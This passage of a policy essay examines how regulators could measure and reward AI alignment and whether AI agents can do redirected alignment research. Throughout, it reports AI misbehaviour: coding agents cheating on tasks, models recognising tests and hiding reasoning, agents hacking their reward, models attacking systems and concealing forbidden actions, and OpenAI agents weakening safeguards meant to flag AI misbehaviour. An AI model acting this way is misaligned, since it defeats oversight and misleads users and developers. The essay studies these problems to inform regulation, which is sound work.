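The simplest improvement is to use several tests. Suppose each of three tests catches a badly aligned model half the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the model has a one-in-eight chance of getting past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, such as when the same AI model judges every transcript, the chance is still one in two. A model should also have to pass each test separately, because an average would let a good score on a flattery test make up for a bad one on a deception test.

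Independence from the companies matters too. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers would trust its results. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the software as a collaboration with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Petri comes with more than 170 test situations that anybody can read, so a developer could train its model to handle them. A regulator could write its own and keep them secret. If a model cheated in 2% of the public situations and 9% of the secret ones, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the company had trained for the test. Companies would still need to know which behaviour the regulator was measuring and what rate was acceptable, or they couldn't tell which research would help them meet the standard. School exams work this way, with a published syllabus and secret questions. If the regulator sent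 its secret situations to the company's computers, staff could record them, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones.

Regulators can also test how well their inspectors find faults. Before using auditing agents on real models, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether the agents find it. Anthropic did this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where the agents uncovered hidden goals, and one of them worked out that a model recommended bottled water too often. If a regulator's inspectors found eight out of ten planted faults, the regulator would know roughly what share of similar faults they were missing, but it wouldn't know about faults that nobody had thought to plant.

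Evaluators inside a company could learn things that outside tests would not reveal. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that made the model much more likely to recognise when it was being tested. After Anthropic removed the data, according to Leike, the model recognised tests less often and was better aligned. An outsider would have seen only the scores. An evaluator with access to the training records could ask about the data and repeat the experiment that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards this kind of arrangement. A law could guarantee such access and pay the evaluators from public money or a general levy.

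Liability doesn't require test scores, because a court can look at the damage a model has done. It also gives companies a reason to worry about faults that regulators haven't thought of. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion. A company may also expect to escape blame. The risk of a large penalty did not deter Volkswagen, whose deception eventually cost it more than $30 billion. Liability would therefore work best for frequent, traceable harm, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files and lies about it.

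The European Union responded to the Volkswagen scandal by adding emissions tests on real roads. An AI regulator could similarly require companies to check a sample of what their models do for customers, with privacy protections, and compare it with test results. This would reveal a coding agent that cheats more at work than in tests, but not how a model would act if it had a chance to escape human control, because ordinary customers rarely give it one.

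### What a rule could reward today

These methods are good enough for a law to reward some kinds of alignment.

| Behaviour | What a regulator could measure now | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents cheating on tasks | How often they cheat on secret tasks and in real use | A maximum rate that falls over time |
| Going along with harmful requests | Results from several tests that broadly agree | A minimum level of resistance without help from a separate filter |
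| Deceiving or flattering users | Petri scores compared with those of earlier models | Improvement in new, secret situations |
| Hiding shortcuts from written reasoning | The share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention | Limits on training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning |
| Behaving well once nobody can supervise the model | Nothing reliable | No score yet, so public funding for research |

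The maximum rate for cheating is the best place to start, because inspectors can check the answer to a coding task, customers would benefit, and researchers already know several ways to reduce cheating. Regulators would need to tighten the limit regularly to keep companies improving, which the scrubber rule failed to do. The requirement on reasoning would be easy to meet for companies that already avoid such penalties, as Google says it does, and would stop others from making their scores look better by making their models less honest.

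Regulators can't yet write a rule that rewards progress on AI behaviour that humans can't supervise. For work that is important but hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend paying people without tying their pay to a score, and assigning the work to different people from those paid by results. A government could do this by giving long grants to researchers outside the companies' compliance teams. Since experts disagree about which approach will work, it would make sense to fund several rival ones and expect some to fail. Research on better tests deserves a large share of the money, because each reliable new test would let regulators reward a kind of alignment that now has to be left to grants.

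## Whether AI systems can do the redirected research

A company can double the number of AI agents working on alignment in an afternoon, without retraining them, paying them more or getting them interested in the subject. The studies of physicists, biomedical scientists and energy inventors may therefore understate how fast a law could redirect research.

The company would instead have to move computing power, which it needs to run the agents and their experiments. It would also need people to set the agents' tasks and check their results. Capabilities teams want the same chips and people.

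### Moving computing power between projects

In August 2026, OpenAI showed how quickly a company can move computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

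Those percentages imply that, out of every 100 chips, Astra-class work had about 25 before the restriction and 10 after it, while the number used for other models rose from 75 to 87. Only about two chips in 100 left this kind of work. OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the freed chips, and there is no sign that they chose alignment. A rule that restricts dangerous research can free a lot of computing power without any of it going to safety.

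An earlier restriction moved work towards safety. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power in its Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. Researchers needed those improvements before they could return to their ordinary work, and a licence is supposed to create demand for safety work in the same way. But OpenAI was mainly strengthening its test environments and monitoring, so the episode is better evidence about security than about alignment.

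Researchers at OpenAI also moved into safety work. The company sorts their contributions by subject and measures them in workweeks. Safety and alignment contributions rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any research area, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff changing subject and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. No law required the increase, and the figure doesn't separate alignment from other safety work.

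OpenAI had tried to reserve computing power for alignment once before. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then running many copies of it.

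The promise covered 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so the promised share would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be 2% of the final total. The team apparently didn't get even the original amount. Arbel puts its actual share at 1% to 2%, and Leike complained when he left in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it.

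A law could make such a promise enforceable, but inspectors would need to see how companies used their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. Regular figures would matter more for agents than for people, because a company can move agents back to capabilities research as easily as it moved them out, while an engineer who has spent two years learning alignment has some reason to stay.

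### How much work agents finish

OpenAI published its latest figures on agents in November, in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The report estimates how often agents finished tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

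The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

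Agents are weaker at deciding what to do. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so this weakness may not last.

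In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A company with 500 researchers who each used that much would spend $1.2 million a day, and moving a tenth of that to alignment would provide $120,000. An alignment experiment that Anthropic ran in April cost $22 for each hour an agent worked, including the cost of training models. At that rate, $120,000 buys about 5,450 agent-hours a day, as many hours as 680 people would work in eight-hour shifts. McAleese counted about 600 people in the field of technical AI safety in 2025.

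The company would not get 680 researchers' worth of results, though. An agent can work on a task for many hours and fail. Anthropic's experiment also used very small models, and testing whether a method works on a frontier model costs far more. Spending can even rise when output doesn't. OpenAI's median daily spending rose by 62% between September and October, which the company said could be partly due to a switch to more expensive models.

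The work left to people also limits how much agents can speed up research. If people do a fifth of the work on an alignment project, choosing the question and checking the answer, and agents do the rest ten times as fast as people would, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% as long as before, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents' part took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' time.

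Alignment was already short of experienced supervisors before AI agents arrived. A law requiring companies to give alignment more chips would therefore achieve more if it also got them to free some senior researchers to direct the work.

### What happened when agents did alignment research

In its April experiment, Anthropic had agents try to raise the performance gap recovered, which is on Leike's list and measures how well a weak model can train a stronger one.

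Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the work. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a shared forum and access to a server that scored its attempts. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work cost about $18,000, less than two weeks' pay at the top salary METR was offering.

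The comparison favored the agents. They started from what the researchers had achieved and worked for 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, against 14 days for the two researchers. But a company that wants the answer will hardly mind the extra hours if the agents cost so little.

The bigger problem is that the gains the agents found vanished in production, according to The Decoder. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary of the experiment, adds that the agents discovered ways to hack their reward. One would expect both when agents try hundreds of ideas against a single score, because some ideas will raise the score on the models and questions being tested without being much use elsewhere.

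The experiment therefore shows that agents can make very fast progress on an alignment problem that has a score, but it is much weaker evidence that they can solve the problem the score represents.

Anthropic has since given Claude the more practical task of training models by itself to do better on several public benchmarks for faults such as deception and sycophancy. If this works reliably, companies could soon comply cheaply with a rule about those faults. It would also make benchmarks easier to game, because agents can search for ways to raise a score far more thoroughly than people can.

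### Which alignment problems have a check

Mathematics has moved so fast partly because software can check a proof written in a formal language, confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Agents can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures before a person reads anything. Developers can also train models on such problems without rewarding arguments that merely sound convincing.

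Without that check, errors can go unnoticed until after publication, as happened with OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October. The Rundown AI reports that the release included formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Proof-checking software would catch a wrong sign, but only in an argument that somebody had written in formal language.

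A formal proof also establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. Mathematicians can usually state precisely what they want to prove, but nobody can yet state "this model reliably pursues what its developers intend" in a form that a computer could check. A proof about a model might therefore be correct even though the model is dangerous.

A few safety problems come close to having a good test of success. One is finding jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, because an attack either produces the forbidden answer or doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October with an automated system. This work was on misuse filters, not alignment, but it suggests how quickly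 companies can automate safety research when success is easy to recognise.

Computers can partly check interpretability research. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that people can't read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one copy of the model to describe the list in words and another to rebuild the list from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original. A computer can measure how close it is, so nobody has to judge each description.

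The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so what the computer measures is not quite what researchers want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared the tool's descriptions with the results of other methods. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also gave the tool to agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Researchers could score the investigations because they had chosen the fault themselves.

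The quality of review matters more as the number of results grows. Suppose agents produce 1,000 alignment results, 460 of which are sound, and reviewers accept all 460.

| Share of unsound results that reviewers catch | Results accepted | Unsound share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 460 | 0% |
| 90% | 514 | 11% |
| 50% | 730 | 37% |

Mathematics is in the top row because it has proof checkers. Alignment research without a good check could easily be in the bottom row, where other researchers would waste a lot of time building on wrong results. Doubling the number of agents would double the number of errors, and reviewers with twice as much to read might catch a smaller share of them.

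### Why interpretability researchers changed their priorities

Researchers' choices also give some idea of which work is tractable. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into words has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

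Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up on reverse-engineering whole models and turned to problems where experiments show whether a method is working. Two of the field's leading teams have therefore left its most ambitious programme, which is a fairly strong sign that the programme was not about to succeed.

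Tractability was one reason and urgency was another, since a team with an urgent problem may put off a promising long-term project. Lindsey explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Anthropic needs to find out why, and it needs monitors that examine the model's internals.

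The change suggests that companies would probably put new money and computing power into monitors and investigations, which they need now and know how to improve. That work would be useful, and AI agents could do much of it. But frontier developers already prefer research that produces useful results within 18 months, and a law that rewarded quick results would strengthen that preference. If controlling a superintelligence turns out to require a full understanding of neural networks, someone other than these companies may have to fund that research.

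### Whether alignment can gain on capabilities

OpenAI makes the optimistic case that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It says its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI is right, each better model would make alignment research cheaper, and a law passed in 2027 could redirect far more work than a study of today's human researchers would suggest.

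But the same agents speed up capabilities research, and they already do a lot of it. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR, which examined Anthropic from outside, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

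The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose that, without help from AI, developers would build a dangerous system in six years and alignment researchers would need nine years to learn how to control it.

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of alignment | Dangerous system arrives | Alignment methods arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 years | 9 years |
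| 2× | 2× | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 3× | 2× | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2× | 3× | 3 years | 3 years |

If agents help alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment still comes too late. The third row is a real possibility, because capabilities researchers usually have a score that shows whether an idea worked and alignment researchers often don't. A rule would have to produce something like the last row, by moving computing power and supervisors from capabilities to alignment. Faster agents don't help other safety efforts. A legislature will not pass a law three times as fast because companies have better AI, so a general speed-up leaves less time for regulation itself.

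One possible way round this is to train agents in skills that matter more for alignment than for capabilities research, such as weighing philosophical arguments. An agent could become much better at discussing what an AI ought to value without getting any better at designing chips or training runs. But a method for teaching good judgement on questions without clear answers would probably be useful for capabilities research too, and companies would have a strong incentive to copy it.

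OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The agents may also be untrustworthy. A misaligned agent could do poor alignment research that looks good, either because training has rewarded it for pleasing reviewers or because it is deliberately protecting faults like its own. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Bad capabilities research is usually easy to spot because the new model performs no better than the old one, but a bad alignment method might produce a model that seems fine until it fails when the stakes are high. And if a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they may all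 miss the same errors, so having them check one another would add little.

Companies can reduce this risk by mixing in research questions whose answers they already know and checking whether the agents get them right. They can also have an older, more trusted model review the work and ask people to repeat the most important experiments. These precautions take supervisors' time, but they don't require solving alignment for superintelligence first. The agents only have to be good enough to help and weak enough that people can still check what they do.

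Agents may be most useful in the period when they can do serious alignment research and people can still supervise them. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one could give alignment researchers some of that time. At 5,450 agent-hours a day, a 90-day wait would provide about 490,000 agent-hours for alignment. But the proposal doesn't require companies to use the time that way. If OpenAI's experience in August is a guide, most of the chips would go to capabilities research on older models unless the law required otherwise.
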